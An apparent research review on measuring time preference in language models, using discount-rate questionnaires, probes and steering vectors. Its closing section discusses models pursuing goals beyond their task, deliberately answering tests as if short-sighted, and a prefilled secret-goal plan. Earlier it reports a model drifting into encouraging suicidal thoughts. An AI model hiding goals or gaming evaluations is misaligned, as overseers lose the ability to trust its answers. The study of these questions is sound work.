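The conversion has limits. GPT-4 and Qwen3-8B come from different years, and one chose between tokens while the other chose between dollars. The sooner option was a month away for GPT-4 but immediate on the Kirby questionnaire, so present bias could lower only the estimates from the questionnaire. The formulas also affect the comparison. A reward keeps more of its value for GPT-4 than for Kirby's controls at 186 days but less at three years, because GPT-4's exponential curve eventually falls faster than the controls' hyperbolic one. The curves cross at about 27 months, far beyond any delay on the questionnaire, so the last column is an extrapolation for the two respondents with a k. Giving people and models the same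 items would avoid most of these problems.

### Discount factors from a job search

Researchers can also infer a model's patience from its behaviour in a task that has no questions about dated payments. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used a job-search problem that the economist John McCall published in 1970. An unemployed worker receives a benefit and one wage offer each day, and can either accept the offer and keep that wage permanently or wait for another offer the next day. More patient workers hold out for higher wages, so the lowest wage a model accepts implies a discount factor.

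Suppose the benefit is $50 a day and each offer is either $100 or $200, with equal odds. If d is the discount factor for one day, accepting $100 is worth 100/(1 − d) in total. A worker who is indifferent between accepting and rejecting it expects the next offer to be worth 150/(1 − d) on average, so

100/(1 − d) = 50 + d × 150/(1 − d)

which gives d = 0.5. A worker with a lower d takes the $100, and one with a higher d waits.

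Cook and colleagues gave open-weight models many such problems, with different benefits, wages and daily risks of dying. They framed each problem as a job search or the sale of a good or financial asset, partly because many models recognised the textbook version. The larger models usually behaved as if they had a lowest acceptable offer, and Gemma 3 27B did so nearly every time in all three framings. The smallest model, Mistral v0.3 7B, accepted almost every offer. The two reasoning-trained versions of Microsoft's Phi 4 did worse than the ordinary version.

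The story and the numbers in the problem explained 83% to 93% of the variation in the lowest acceptable offers, but only 8% to 60% of the variation in the discount factors those offers implied. Some of this difference is expected, because any sensible worker asks for more when wages are higher. The same pattern would also appear if the models followed a rule of thumb, such as accepting anything comfortably above the average offer. The average discount factor was generally between 0.2 and 0.8, and for a given model and story, discount factors typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 across problems. Personas made almost no difference.

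The story also changed how the models ranked by patience. Switching from the asset sale to the job search raised the discount factor of Mistral Small 3.1 by 0.46 and lowered that of OLMo 2 by 0.52. With the other features of the problem held constant, Mistral moved from the least patient of seven models to the second most patient, and OLMo moved from the most patient to the second least patient.

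Taken literally, these discount factors are implausibly low. At 0.8 a day, $100 due in 30 days is worth 12 cents now, whereas Kirby's controls would value it at about $72. The job-search prompt also told the model to maximise its lifetime income. Under that instruction, a dollar earned in ten years counts as much as a dollar earned today, apart from the risk of dying first, so time preference should not affect the choice. A model that accepts a low offer has therefore probably solved the problem badly, and the better results of the larger models are consistent with this. The study is good evidence that small and mid-sized models struggle with sequential decisions, but weak evidence of how patient they are.

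### Changing contexts and mixed orderings

Preferences can vary a lot without being random. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 50, which included sums of money, human lives saved and an AI avoiding shutdown. The models chose while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no writing task.

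The rankings from any two contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The correlation was high largely because some comparisons are easy, such as a nuclear war against a gain of $1. Exchange rates between outcomes, calculated as ratios of their utilities, were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The typical shift between two contexts was smaller, a factor of 1.55, because the 2.47 figure compares the extremes of five values.

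Trhlik and colleagues did not include delayed payments, but a discount factor is an exchange rate between dates, so it is the same kind of quantity as those that shifted in their study. Their condition with no task produced the second most divergent rankings, after Reddit, so it was not a neutral midpoint. A k measured by a questionnaire with no surrounding task may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model trades off dates while drafting a financial plan.

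Such variation could arise because a model draws on several orderings, each consistent in itself. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this idea by having seven open-weight models repeatedly compare jokes, potential victims of a runaway car, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model's answers come from a single noisy ordering, and it chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more than noise could explain in nearly every case. In most cases, a mixture of up to five orderings predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ordering. Some models needed only one, though, including Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks.

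A model can produce several orderings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population among the 50 cities in some orderings and 41st in another, which is confusion about a fact. A model that sometimes misreads a delay could similarly give a mixture of patient and impatient answers.

A model that switches between two discount rates would leave a recognisable pattern on the Kirby questionnaire. Suppose it receives each item in a fresh conversation and answers half the time with k = 0.001 and half the time with k = 0.05. On the 12 items with indifference rates between those values, it would choose the later reward about half the time. A model with a single k and some random error would do so at only one point on the scale, and would choose the later reward more often above that point. Pooling the mixed answers would suggest a k of around 0.007, which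 matches neither rate.

### Splitting the variance of k

A researcher who runs several models repeatedly on several equivalent prompts can measure how much of the variation in k comes from differences between the models. The table below uses invented values of the base-10 logarithm of k, so −3 means k = 0.001 and −2 means k = 0.01. Both cases contain the same four values.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
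|---|---|---|---|
| Stable case, model A | −3.0 | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Stable case, model B | −2.2 | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| Unstable case, model A | −3.0 | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| Unstable case, model B | −2.2 | −2.8 | −2.5 |

The overall average is −2.5 in both cases. In the stable case, each model's average is 0.4 away from it, so the model part of the variance is 0.4² = 0.16. In the unstable case, the model part is zero. The prompt averages are −2.6 and −2.4 in both cases, so the prompt part is 0.1² = 0.01. The remaining variation between cells is the part of the prompt effect that differs between models. If individual runs also fall 0.1 above or below the values in the table, sampling adds another 0.01.

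| Part of the variance | Stable case | Unstable case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.16 | 0 |
| Prompt, same effect on both models | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Prompt, different effect on each model | 0 | 0.16 |
| Sampling | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Model's share of the total | 89% | 0% |

A prompt effect that is the same for every model is less of a problem than one that differs between models, because it doesn't change how the models rank.

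The human retest correlation of 0.67 offers a rough threshold for calling k a trait. It means that about two thirds of the variance in people's scores comes from lasting differences between them. A model share of that size across equivalent wordings would make k about as stable as it is in people. The share alone isn't enough, since it would be low for a group of models that all had the same perfectly stable k. The prompt parts should therefore also be small in absolute terms, with a standard deviation well below 0.4, which is one step on the Kirby scale. (The 12.6-fold rise after the pressure follow-up is 1.1 on this scale, though that message was hardly an equivalent wording.)

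The risk estimates from Buchanan and Foster allow a real calculation of this kind, with seven open-weight models and three neutral wordings. The model share of the variance is zero for both β and its logarithm, after a correction for the fact that averages of only three estimates would differ somewhat even if the models didn't. This result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 8B, whose β was close to zero under one wording. Without that model, the share is 26% for β and 41% for its logarithm, still well below two thirds. The order of the seven models under the original wording also barely predicted their order in the compact format, with a rank correlation of 0.14.

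Time preference might be more stable than this, and a fairly small experiment could check. Testing ten models on ten equivalent wordings, with five runs of each combination, would take 500 Kirby questionnaires, fewer than the 630 that Ozer and Nti collected in fresh conversations. Repeating the experiment with a price list would also test whether the two instruments agree.

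## Time preference in a model's internal activations

The tests so far rely on a model's answers or on the probabilities of those answers. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes before it answers. If a stable time preference underlies the shifting answers, it might be easier to find in the activations.

A language model has a long list of activations for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Rios-Sialer and colleagues mainly studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that followed option order so closely in the deadline test. It has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35, and each layer has 2,560 activations per token.

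### Probes, patching and steering vectors

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. To tell short-term from long-term text, they fit the weights w and the constant b in

P(long-term) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations for one token and w·h is their weighted sum. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain the distinction in a simple form, but the model may not use it.

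Activation patching tests whether a particular component affects the choice. The researcher runs two prompts that lead to different choices, such as one with a deadline and one without, and copies the component's output from the first run into the second. The result is

recovery = (patched − second)/(first − second)

where each term is the log-odds of the same choice in that run. Suppose the log-odds of taking the early sum are 3 with the deadline and −3 without it. If copying one attention step raises the second figure from −3 to 0, the recovery is 50%. Copying in the opposite direction shows how much of the first run's choice depends on the component.

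Steering adds a vector to the activations, as in the experiment on sadness. Researchers often obtain the vector by subtracting the activations for one kind of text from those for another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a "myopia" vector based on questions such as whether to take $10 now or $100 after a week. The model processes each question twice, once with the letter of the $10 option filled in as the answer and once with the letter of the $100 option. Because the researcher supplies both answers, the vector doesn't show which one the model would choose.

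### Locating the choice in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507

Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained their probe on 300 pairs of answers that contain no time words. For example, one pair answers a question about what an organization should focus on with "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development". The best probe, at layer 26, classified 119 of the 120 held-out answers correctly (99.2%). It also scored above 95% on answers that state a time explicitly, such as "this quarter" and "in 20 years".

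But the probe classified the text of answers that the researchers supplied, not answers that the model chose. The result shows that the model distinguishes short-term from long-term ideas, which it would need to do just to understand the question. Part of the distinction comes from the words themselves, since a probe at layer 0 was already right about 80% of the time.

The patching experiment did involve choices, in 71 pairs of investment prompts. In one pair, the model took $20,000 in six months when the prompt set an eight-month deadline, and $500,000 in ten years when there was no deadline. Copying all the activations for one token from the first run into the second had little effect at layer 20 but reversed the choice completely by layer 24. Across all 71 pairs, attention at layer 24 was the most important single component. Replacing its output removed about 56% of the difference between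 the two runs.

Probing, patching and two approximations of patching that need less compute all pointed to layers 17–35. That range covers 19 of the model's 36 layers, so this agreement doesn't narrow the location much. Every method except probing also pointed more specifically to attention at layer 24, as did a further patching experiment in which the model classified goals as short-term or long-term.

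It is less clear how much of this concerns time preference. Both prompts stated a deadline in 57 of the 71 pairs, and neither did in 10. Discounting is about choices without a deadline, so only those 10 pairs give direct evidence on it. In those pairs, the effect was mostly limited to attention in layers 21 and 22. The wider region isn't specific to time either, since another probe used layers 19–31 to predict with about 95% accuracy whether a chain of reasoning contained errors.

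The location may also be harder to pin down in larger models. Across nine Qwen3 models, the attention effect peaked about 60–70% of the way through the layers. But the best single attention step recovered around 90% of the choice in the smallest models and only 18–30% in those with 4 to 14 billion parameters. (The figures for the smallest models are unreliable, because some of them barely distinguished the two prompts to begin with.)

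### From an ordered timeline to a binary choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to study how the model represents deadlines. They analyzed activations from 4,588 prompts, most with a deadline between one second and five centuries. The activations formed clusters ordered by the deadline's length. However, the order was reversed at some points in the prompt and became stable only at the end of the user's turn.

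A few fixed tokens separate the user's turn from the model's. At the first of these tokens, the activations were ordered by deadline, but those from prompts that led to an early choice overlapped with those from prompts that led to a late one. Three tokens later, the two groups had separated. The researchers conclude that attention, mainly in layers 18–24, converts the ordered deadlines into a binary choice across these tokens.

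By the end of the boundary, the two groups were distinct even at layer 0. A decision made in layers 18–24 can't explain this separation, because information only moves from lower layers to higher ones. A simpler feature of the prompt that tends to go with the choice, such as the deadline, must separate the groups at layer 0.

### Steering towards the long term

Rios-Sialer and colleagues turned the weights of their layer-26 probe into a steering vector. On 20 questions, they compared the probabilities of a long-term and a short-term completion. Steering at layer 22 with strength 50 raised the average difference in log-probability from 0.17 to 1.39, which corresponds to raising the odds of the long-term completion over the short-term one from about 1.2 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

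The vector worked best in layers 19–22 and much less well in layer 26, where the probe was most accurate. The model's text became incoherent at strength 60.

Steering also changed the model's answers to open questions, such as how a team should handle a major challenge. Steering in one direction added words like "resilient" and "future-ready", while steering in the other added urgency and immediate steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored these answers partly by how often they used time-related words, so a change in vocabulary alone would have changed the score.

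Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested a similar vector on choices that involve a trade-off between amount and delay, unlike the questions above. They built the vector by subtracting Qwen3-32B's average activations for short-term answers from its average activations for long-term ones. They then asked the model, from a user's point of view, whether to take one sum now or another after a delay of between an hour and ten years. The table shows how many times larger the later sum had to be for the model to be indifferent, averaged over 12 delays, with the vector applied at layer 40.

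| Steering | Later sum ÷ immediate sum at indifference | Share of later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest, towards short-term | 8.34 | 36% |
| None | 2.67 | 55% |
| Strongest, towards long-term | 1.12 | 80% |

At ten years, the ratio was about 1.8 with long-term steering, equivalent to a δ of 0.06. With short-term steering, the model chose the immediate sum even when the delayed sum was 100 times larger, so its δ was at least 0.58. Random vectors of the same length had smaller effects, in no consistent direction.

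This is the best evidence so far that such a vector affects discounting. The vector came from answers about roadmaps and priorities, yet it changed choices about money. Most of the change in the ratio came at long delays. If the vector had only made the model say "now" more often, the ratio should have risen about as much at one hour as at ten years.

The strongest vector was between 36% and 63% as long as the activations it was added to, which is a large disturbance. Moderate long-term steering also made the model's travel plans pass more common-sense checks, so the vector affects more than preferences. Mráz and Shenk warn that it may carry a general style of short-term or long-term answer, with differences in abstraction and urgency. They did not compare the vector's effects with those of a prompt that asks the model to think long-term.

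### Risk and patience

Steering a model with a vector for one preference can also change another. Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, trained a probe on prompts that elicited risk-averse and risk-seeking answers from several models. The probe gave a direction in the activations that ordered the models' choices between lotteries. Steering towards risk seeking also lowered the discount rate implied by the models' choices, and steering towards risk aversion raised it. Steering had only a weak effect on dictator games, in which a player divides money with someone else, and this effect varied between models.

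Leng and Nguyen cite research finding that more risk-averse people tend to be more patient, whereas the models showed the opposite relationship. In a January 2026 talk for the seminar series Metrics and Models, Leng suggested that risk and patience are connected differently inside language models.

The comparison with people is loose, however. The human correlation comes from comparing different people, whereas steering changes a single model. Income or education may make people both cautious and patient, in which case making one person more cautious wouldn't necessarily make that person more patient.

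The result in the models may not involve time preference, because a later payment is also less certain. If a chooser with a δ of 0.05 acts as though one payment in five will fail within a year, the measured rate is 0.31. If the chooser acts as though two in five will fail, the measured rate is 0.75. Steering towards risk aversion could raise the measured rate in this way without changing δ. Repeating the experiment with prompts that guarantee both payments would help separate the two explanations.

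### A concept of the long term

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's internal activations represented deadlines in order from seconds to centuries, but with a two-year deadline, the model's choice still depended on which option was listed first.

Steering a model towards later payments doesn't show that it has come to value later outcomes more, because a vector can represent a concept without representing a preference for it. A vector made from sentences about the sea would probably lead a model to recommend more seaside holidays, whether or not it had favoured them before. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) built one of their vectors from lists of words associated with risk and safety. A "long-term" vector may work in the same way, making the ten-year option fit better with the rest of the model's activations, so that the model chooses the later payment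 more often without valuing later outcomes more in general.

### An experiment across currencies, personas and languages

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, repeatedly asked Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B which of two tasks they would do. They calculated a utility for each task from the choices and trained a probe to predict it from the model's internal activations. The probe predicted utilities better than one that used only a separate model's encoding of the task text. Researchers could adapt this experiment to study time preference.

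The probe also worked, to some extent, on personas it had not been trained on. An evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's, but the assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. That explains only about 6% of the variance, though a probe that only reproduced the assistant's preferences should have had a negative correlation. Steering had a much larger effect. In Gemma, adding the vector to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% at strongly negative strengths to 95% at strongly positive ones, across six personas.

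A researcher could train a probe to predict a payment's present value, using the model's own choices between dated payments in English, in dollars and with no persona. The probe could predict much of that value from the amount and date alone, so the researcher would need to test whether its prediction changes when the discount rate k changes but the payment doesn't. On the Kirby questionnaire, Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025 with the stable-job persona and 0.0041 with the heroin-user persona. A payment of $55 in 60 days is therefore worth 55/1.15, or about $47.80, with the stable-job persona and 55/1.246, or about $44.10, with the heroin-user persona. A probe that detected only the amount and date would predict the same value for both.

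If a probe trained on dollar questions in English has found a general representation of time preference, it should also predict choices in kroner, in Mandarin and with other personas. Steering along its vector should change the discount rate k by a similar factor in each case. Steering should have little effect on choices between two sums due on the same date, or between a gamble and a sure sum. If the probe works only for dollar questions in English, it is probably detecting something about that format.

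Even a probe that passed all these tests might not show a stable preference. Gilg and colleagues' probe carried over to other personas because its output changed with the persona. A time-preference probe that did the same would show that the model calculates a discounted value for whichever character it is playing. For the preference to be stable, the measured discount rate, k, would also have to be the same across contexts.

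## Competing explanations of the shifting answers

The shifting answers have four possible explanations. The model may calculate a discounted value for whichever character it is playing, in which case its discount rate will change with the prompt even when the measurement is sound. It may instead have a real time preference that every prompt measures with some error. It may be filling in facts that the prompt leaves out, such as inflation, the reliability of the payer and who gets the money. Or its answers may depend on superficial features of the question, including its resemblance to a well-known test.

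More than one explanation can be true at once, and different ones may be true of different models. But the explanations predict different answers after the same change to the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Noisy preference | Simulated respondent | Missing facts | Surface artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the options | No lasting shift in k | No lasting shift | No lasting shift | Shift |
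| Give the respondent another age or job | No shift | Shift towards people of that kind | Shift only if it changes the need for money | No systematic shift |
| State inflation, payer and recipient in two versions whose k differs | Any gap was chance | Gap remains | Gap closes | Gap remains |
| Disguise a famous test but keep its terms | No shift | No shift | No shift | Shift |

### A real preference measured with noise

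Suppose a model has a fixed k, and each prompt adds a random error to its logarithm:

ln(measured k) = ln(k) + error

If random error caused the shifts, the errors would average out over many prompts, and an irrelevant change would reverse a choice only when the two options were close in value. Buchanan and Foster found that an option's position affected financial choices only in such close cases. But when GPT-4 reasoned before answering, its δ fell by more than random error can explain.

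A defender of this view could add a separate bias for reasoning, for pressure and for each language. The preference would then be compatible with any set of answers, so the explanation would predict nothing until someone could state the size of each bias in advance.

If noise caused the shifts, rewording a prompt should also change the answers about as much as changing the task does, and the shifts should shrink as models improve. Trhlik and colleagues found neither pattern when they asked models to compare countries, for example on which had the better "vibes". The writing task changed the answers far more than paraphrasing or temperature did. In 60 comparisons, each between two tasks on one trait, the country preferences differed significantly in 15 for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, and in 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of that difference may be statistical, since a shift is easier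 to detect in a model that answers consistently. Trhlik and colleagues describe the results as a "context-indexed family of stances", which is hard to reconcile with one preference plus noise.

### Simulating the respondent

The simulation view starts from the fact that a base model, one not yet trained as an assistant, predicts how a text continues. If the text introduces a character, a good prediction is whatever that character would say next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot built on such a model is therefore playing a part. It says this is "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice behind the part.

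They compare the model to an improviser because it doesn't choose one character in advance. Their example is the game of 20 questions. When asked to think of an object, the chatbot doesn't settle on one but gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, it names an object that fits those answers. If the player then regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits.

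A discount rate could come about in the same way. Suppose a prompt is equally compatible with a patient respondent (k = 0.001) and an impatient one (k = 0.05), and the first question offers $19 today or $25 in 53 days. The patient respondent waits 95% of the time and the impatient one 5%. Once the model has answered "later", the probability that it is playing the patient respondent is

(0.5 × 0.95)/(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

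One possible explanation is that the model plays a character and keeps its later answers consistent with its first. If it first chooses to wait for the larger reward, the remaining answers will mostly fit a low discount rate (k), and the questionnaire will get a high consistency score. In another conversation the same model may first choose "today" and then look consistently impatient. If each question came in a fresh conversation, the answers would be a mixture of patient and impatient choices. A researcher could test this by giving one model the Kirby questionnaire twice, once in a single conversation and once with a fresh conversation for each question. Higher consistency in the single conversation wouldn't prove that the model was playing a character, because it might just be copying its earlier answers, but equal consistency would count against this explanation.

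Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, and companies now train their models much further. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to this later training in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns many characters from its training text, and that the later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves. They cite experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also made it express a wish to harm people, but not when the prompts in the training data asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same in both cases, but it was evidence of a malicious Assistant only when the prompts hadn't asked for it to be insecure.

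This version of the simulation view leaves room for a stable time preference. The Assistant could have its own k, just as a character in a novel can be consistently thrifty. A plain question would then measure the Assistant's k, a persona instruction would replace it with someone else's, and a vague prompt would give a mixture. But the model may not keep playing the Assistant for a whole conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that tracks how close the current character is to the default one. In a long conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within a normal range along that direction reduced the problem. A k measured in the first turn may therefore no longer apply later in a long conversation.

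The heroin-user persona fits the simulation view, since it raised k in two Qwen models by nearly the same ratio as in Kirby's study. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on how well a model can stand in for people. It showed GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

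GPT-5.4 could agree with people as often as they agree with each other just by knowing what the average American prefers. If 70% of people prefer the first life, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random person 70% of the time. The result shows that GPT-5.4's answers resemble human ones, but not whether it is predicting human preferences or has acquired similar ones of its own.

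The job-search experiment fits this explanation less well. Cook and colleagues expected their personas to convey different levels of patience, but the persona explained at most about 6% of the variation in a model's behaviour. For Gemma 3 the figure was about 1%, although personas explained roughly 65% of the variation in how the same model divided money with another player. So Gemma can adopt a persona, but doesn't in every task. The personas may have had little effect on job search because the models were instructed to maximise lifetime income.

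### What the models say about their answers

Some models describe their answers as simulations. Mazyaki and colleagues print an exchange in which a DeepSeek chatbot switched to the later payment only at row 7 of the eight-row price list, which is an impatient answer. When asked how it knew, it replied that it had no use for money and had relied on "a model of common human decision-making". Qwen3 and Gemini gave similar replies.

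These remarks illustrate the simulation view but are weak evidence for it. DeepSeek gave its explanation after the choice, in reply to a question that invited a disclaimer, and nothing shows that the same process produced the explanation and the choice. The explanation also wrongly describes the step from 14 to 20 cents as an increase of about 30%, when it is 43%. When the researchers presented the list again, DeepSeek switched at row 5 and explained that as a plausible human answer too.

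In the pilot by Ozer and Nti, Qwen remarked that an AI has no immediate financial need. This is almost the same premise as DeepSeek's, but Qwen gave 27 patient answers with it. A lack of personal preferences therefore doesn't determine what a model will choose. The model can take the larger sum because waiting doesn't matter to it, or it can guess what a person would do. Qwen's premise also doesn't explain why it took today's money on 21 items after the message about pressure, since that message gave it no new use for money.

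### Filling in what the prompt leaves out

A respondent who doesn't know whether a payment will arrive has to guess. Ozer and Nti cite a 2013 experiment by Kidd and colleagues, in which children who waited longer for a second marshmallow did so partly because they trusted the experimenter's promise. GPT-4 discussed risk more in its explanations as the delay grew, which is consistent with a similar judgement about whether the payment would arrive.

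The job-search results are harder to explain this way. In every problem, Cook and colleagues stated the daily chance of dying. When that chance rises, waiting for a better wage becomes less attractive, so the lowest acceptable offer should fall. In seven of eight models, raising the risk by one standard deviation moved the lowest acceptable offer by less than 2, on offers averaging around 200. In the eighth, OLMo 2, it rose by about 6 instead of falling. If these models barely react to a risk that the prompt states, their answers are unlikely to depend on careful guesses about risks it doesn't mention. The models are fairly small, though, and larger ones may do better.

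Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, show how a model's guesses about unstated details can spoil an experiment. They asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper, varied the price of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the normal price, and had the model fill in details that the prompt had left blank. When a product's price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiry date. These things do go together in real shops, but the experiment was supposed to change only the product's price.

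As a result, the model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero. Nearly 1,000 people who answered similar questions bought less as the price rose.

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity. "The product costs $8. Do you buy it?" could ask what happens when an experimenter sets the price at $8, or what shoppers do when they find it at $8. In the notation of causal inference, these are

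P(purchase | do(price)) and P(purchase | price)

The answers differ because a price that someone merely observes also carries information about the shop and the product. One prompt can't produce both correct answers, so a better model won't remove the problem.

The currency of a delayed payment creates the same ambiguity. A researcher who replaces dollars with Turkish lira may want to know what the same person would choose if paid in lira. The model may answer for someone who is likely to receive such an offer, probably a person in Turkey with a Turkish income and experience of high inflation. Suppose it uses a true δ of 0.05 for both currencies. For dollars it assumes 3% inflation and a 2% chance of default within a year, and for lira 30% and 10%. The measured rates for a payment due in a year are

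dollars: 1.05 × 1.03/0.98 − 1 ≈ 0.10

lira: 1.05 × 1.30/0.90 − 1 ≈ 0.52

The measured rate is five times as high in lira, although the time preference is the same. If the prompt guaranteed both payments and adjusted them for inflation, both rates should fall to 0.05. If a gap remained, it would need another explanation, such as the model imitating people it predicts to be less patient.

Large rewards can mislead in a similar way, because a very high return is often a sign of a bad risk. A chooser with δ = 0.05 who sees a 2% risk of not being paid values an offer of $1,100 in a year at $1,027 and prefers it to $1,000 today. If an offer of $3,000 in a year looks like a scam with a 70% risk of not being paid, the same chooser values it at $857 and takes the $1,000. A researcher would see a model that refuses to wait when the reward goes up. GPT-3.5's indifference to the interest rate could partly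 reflect such suspicion, but suspicion can't explain why it often failed to pick the larger of two sums due on the same date.

### The remedy and its cost

Gui and Toubia found that stating the missing facts in the prompt helps only up to a point. When they fixed the price of a rival drink at $8.26, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than that and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers often don't notice the rival's price, but including it in the prompt gives it a large influence on the model's answers. In another test, the average error in predicted purchase rates was 0.225 when the prompt gave 14 demographic facts about each person. It fell to 0.097 after the researchers added a score for how hard the person found it to spend money. Adding the person's discount rate and present bias barely changed the error, and adding several more traits brought it back up to about 0.2.

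A prompt that gives the inflation rate could have the same effect, and lead the model to calculate real returns that most people would ignore.

Their preferred remedy is to reveal the design of the experiment in the prompt, which they call unblinding. The prompt explains that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the experiment. This reduced the error in every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, it fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still a large error for a probability. After training on human answers, the error was 0.134 with ordinary prompts and 0.113 when both the training and test prompts revealed the design.

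Researchers normally hide a study's design from human participants so that participants don't give the answers they think the researcher wants. Unblinding the model, by revealing the design to it, removes that protection. The new prompt also changed the model's task from answering as a customer to predicting customers as an expert, which may explain some of the improvement.

When a model predicts how people choose between $40 now and $55 in two months, its answers give an estimate of those people's discount rate, k. This is useful to a researcher who wants a stand-in for human respondents, but it doesn't measure the model's own preference. To measure that, the prompt would have to keep asking the model to make the choice itself, and add only that the dates vary at random while the payer, recipient and purchasing power stay the same. Even then, the prompt would make it clear that the choice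 was part of an experiment.

### Artefacts and remembered tests

The clearest evidence for surface artefacts comes from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. When the deadline was two years, its choices always followed the order of the options, which no preference, persona or guess about inflation would produce. GPT-5.4's choices hardly ever followed the order, so artefacts can't be the general explanation.

Recall of well-known tests is harder to rule out, because a remembered answer can look sensible. The DeepSeek reply called the price list a classic experiment and named David Laibson, an economist known for work on present bias. The same answer could have come from modelling human choices or from repeating what textbooks report about them.

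Disguising a test can help to separate the two. When Cook and colleagues gave models the dictator game, most offered the other player about half the money. When the prompt described the same payoffs as a currency trade, offers fell towards zero, and two Llama 4 models offered nothing. The models' written reasoning suggested that the disguise had steered them away from research on the original game. But the disguise also replaced a fellow player with an institutional buyer, and few people would feel obliged to share their money equally with a currency dealer. A disguised discounting test would need to change the story without changing how trustworthy the payer seems or how much the respondent needs the money.

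### Preferences that people construct

People also work out some of their preferences when asked, so their discount rates depend on how they are measured too. Someone who thinks models have time preferences can argue that if shifts like these don't disprove time preference in people, they shouldn't disprove it in models either.

Measured time preferences shift with the method in people as well as in models. A person doesn't look up a stored value of k before answering, and a model needn't do so to have a preference. But human k is also stable enough over a year for Ozer and Nti to treat it as a trait. It can be stable in this sense and still shift with the method, because a change of method can raise or lower everyone's k without changing who is more patient than whom.

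People keep their memories, habits, debts and incomes between sessions, so they construct an answer a year later from much of the same material. A model keeps its weights, which contain what it learned about many kinds of people, and the prompt largely determines which kind its answers reflect. Training could still give the Assistant a lasting discount rate (k) of its own.

Retesting a model after a year would mean little, because the same weights given the same prompt produce the same probabilities on any date. The answers would differ only through random sampling. A person who returns after a year has a different mood and bank balance and has had many other conversations, so their discount rate, k, has remained stable through changes that nobody controlled. A fair equivalent for a model would be to change the task, conversation or wording, and these are the changes that have shifted its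 answers.

### From a questionnaire score to long-range goals

AI safety researchers worry that a trained model might give up something in its current task to gain an advantage after the task ends. Such a model would have to care about later outcomes, which is why a low k seems relevant. But the questionnaire offers only hypothetical payments, so the model gives up nothing by answering "later".

A completely myopic model could therefore get the most patient score possible on the Kirby questionnaire. If training has made it care only about how good its present reply looks, and people regard patience as sensible, it will choose the later sum on all 27 questions, and any benefit it gets from those answers will be immediate. A model with no interest in money may also choose the larger number each time. Even a real discount rate (k) for dollars wouldn't show how far ahead the model's other goals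 extend, since the questionnaire's longest delay is 186 days.

An impatient score doesn't rule out distant goals either. The model may be role-playing an impatient person, or it may recognise the test and deliberately answer as if it were short-sighted. It may also choose the earlier money to serve a distant goal. Someone saving for a project ten years away should take $100 today over $105 in a year if they can invest at 10%, because the $100 will grow to $110 in that year.

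How well a patience score can identify models with goals that extend well beyond their current task depends on how differently those models answer from others. In an invented example, one model in ten has such goals, and 90% of those models and 85% of the others answer patiently. A patient score then raises the probability that a model has such goals from 10% to 10.5%, and an impatient one lowers it to about 7%. Even a perfectly repeatable score could therefore be nearly useless for identifying these models.

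A model's statements about its goals can be misleading too. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it, including words about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with a plan to make paperclips, the standard example of a dangerous AI goal. They think it very unlikely that training had given Claude this goal, and more likely that the model drew on a familiar character from stories about AI.

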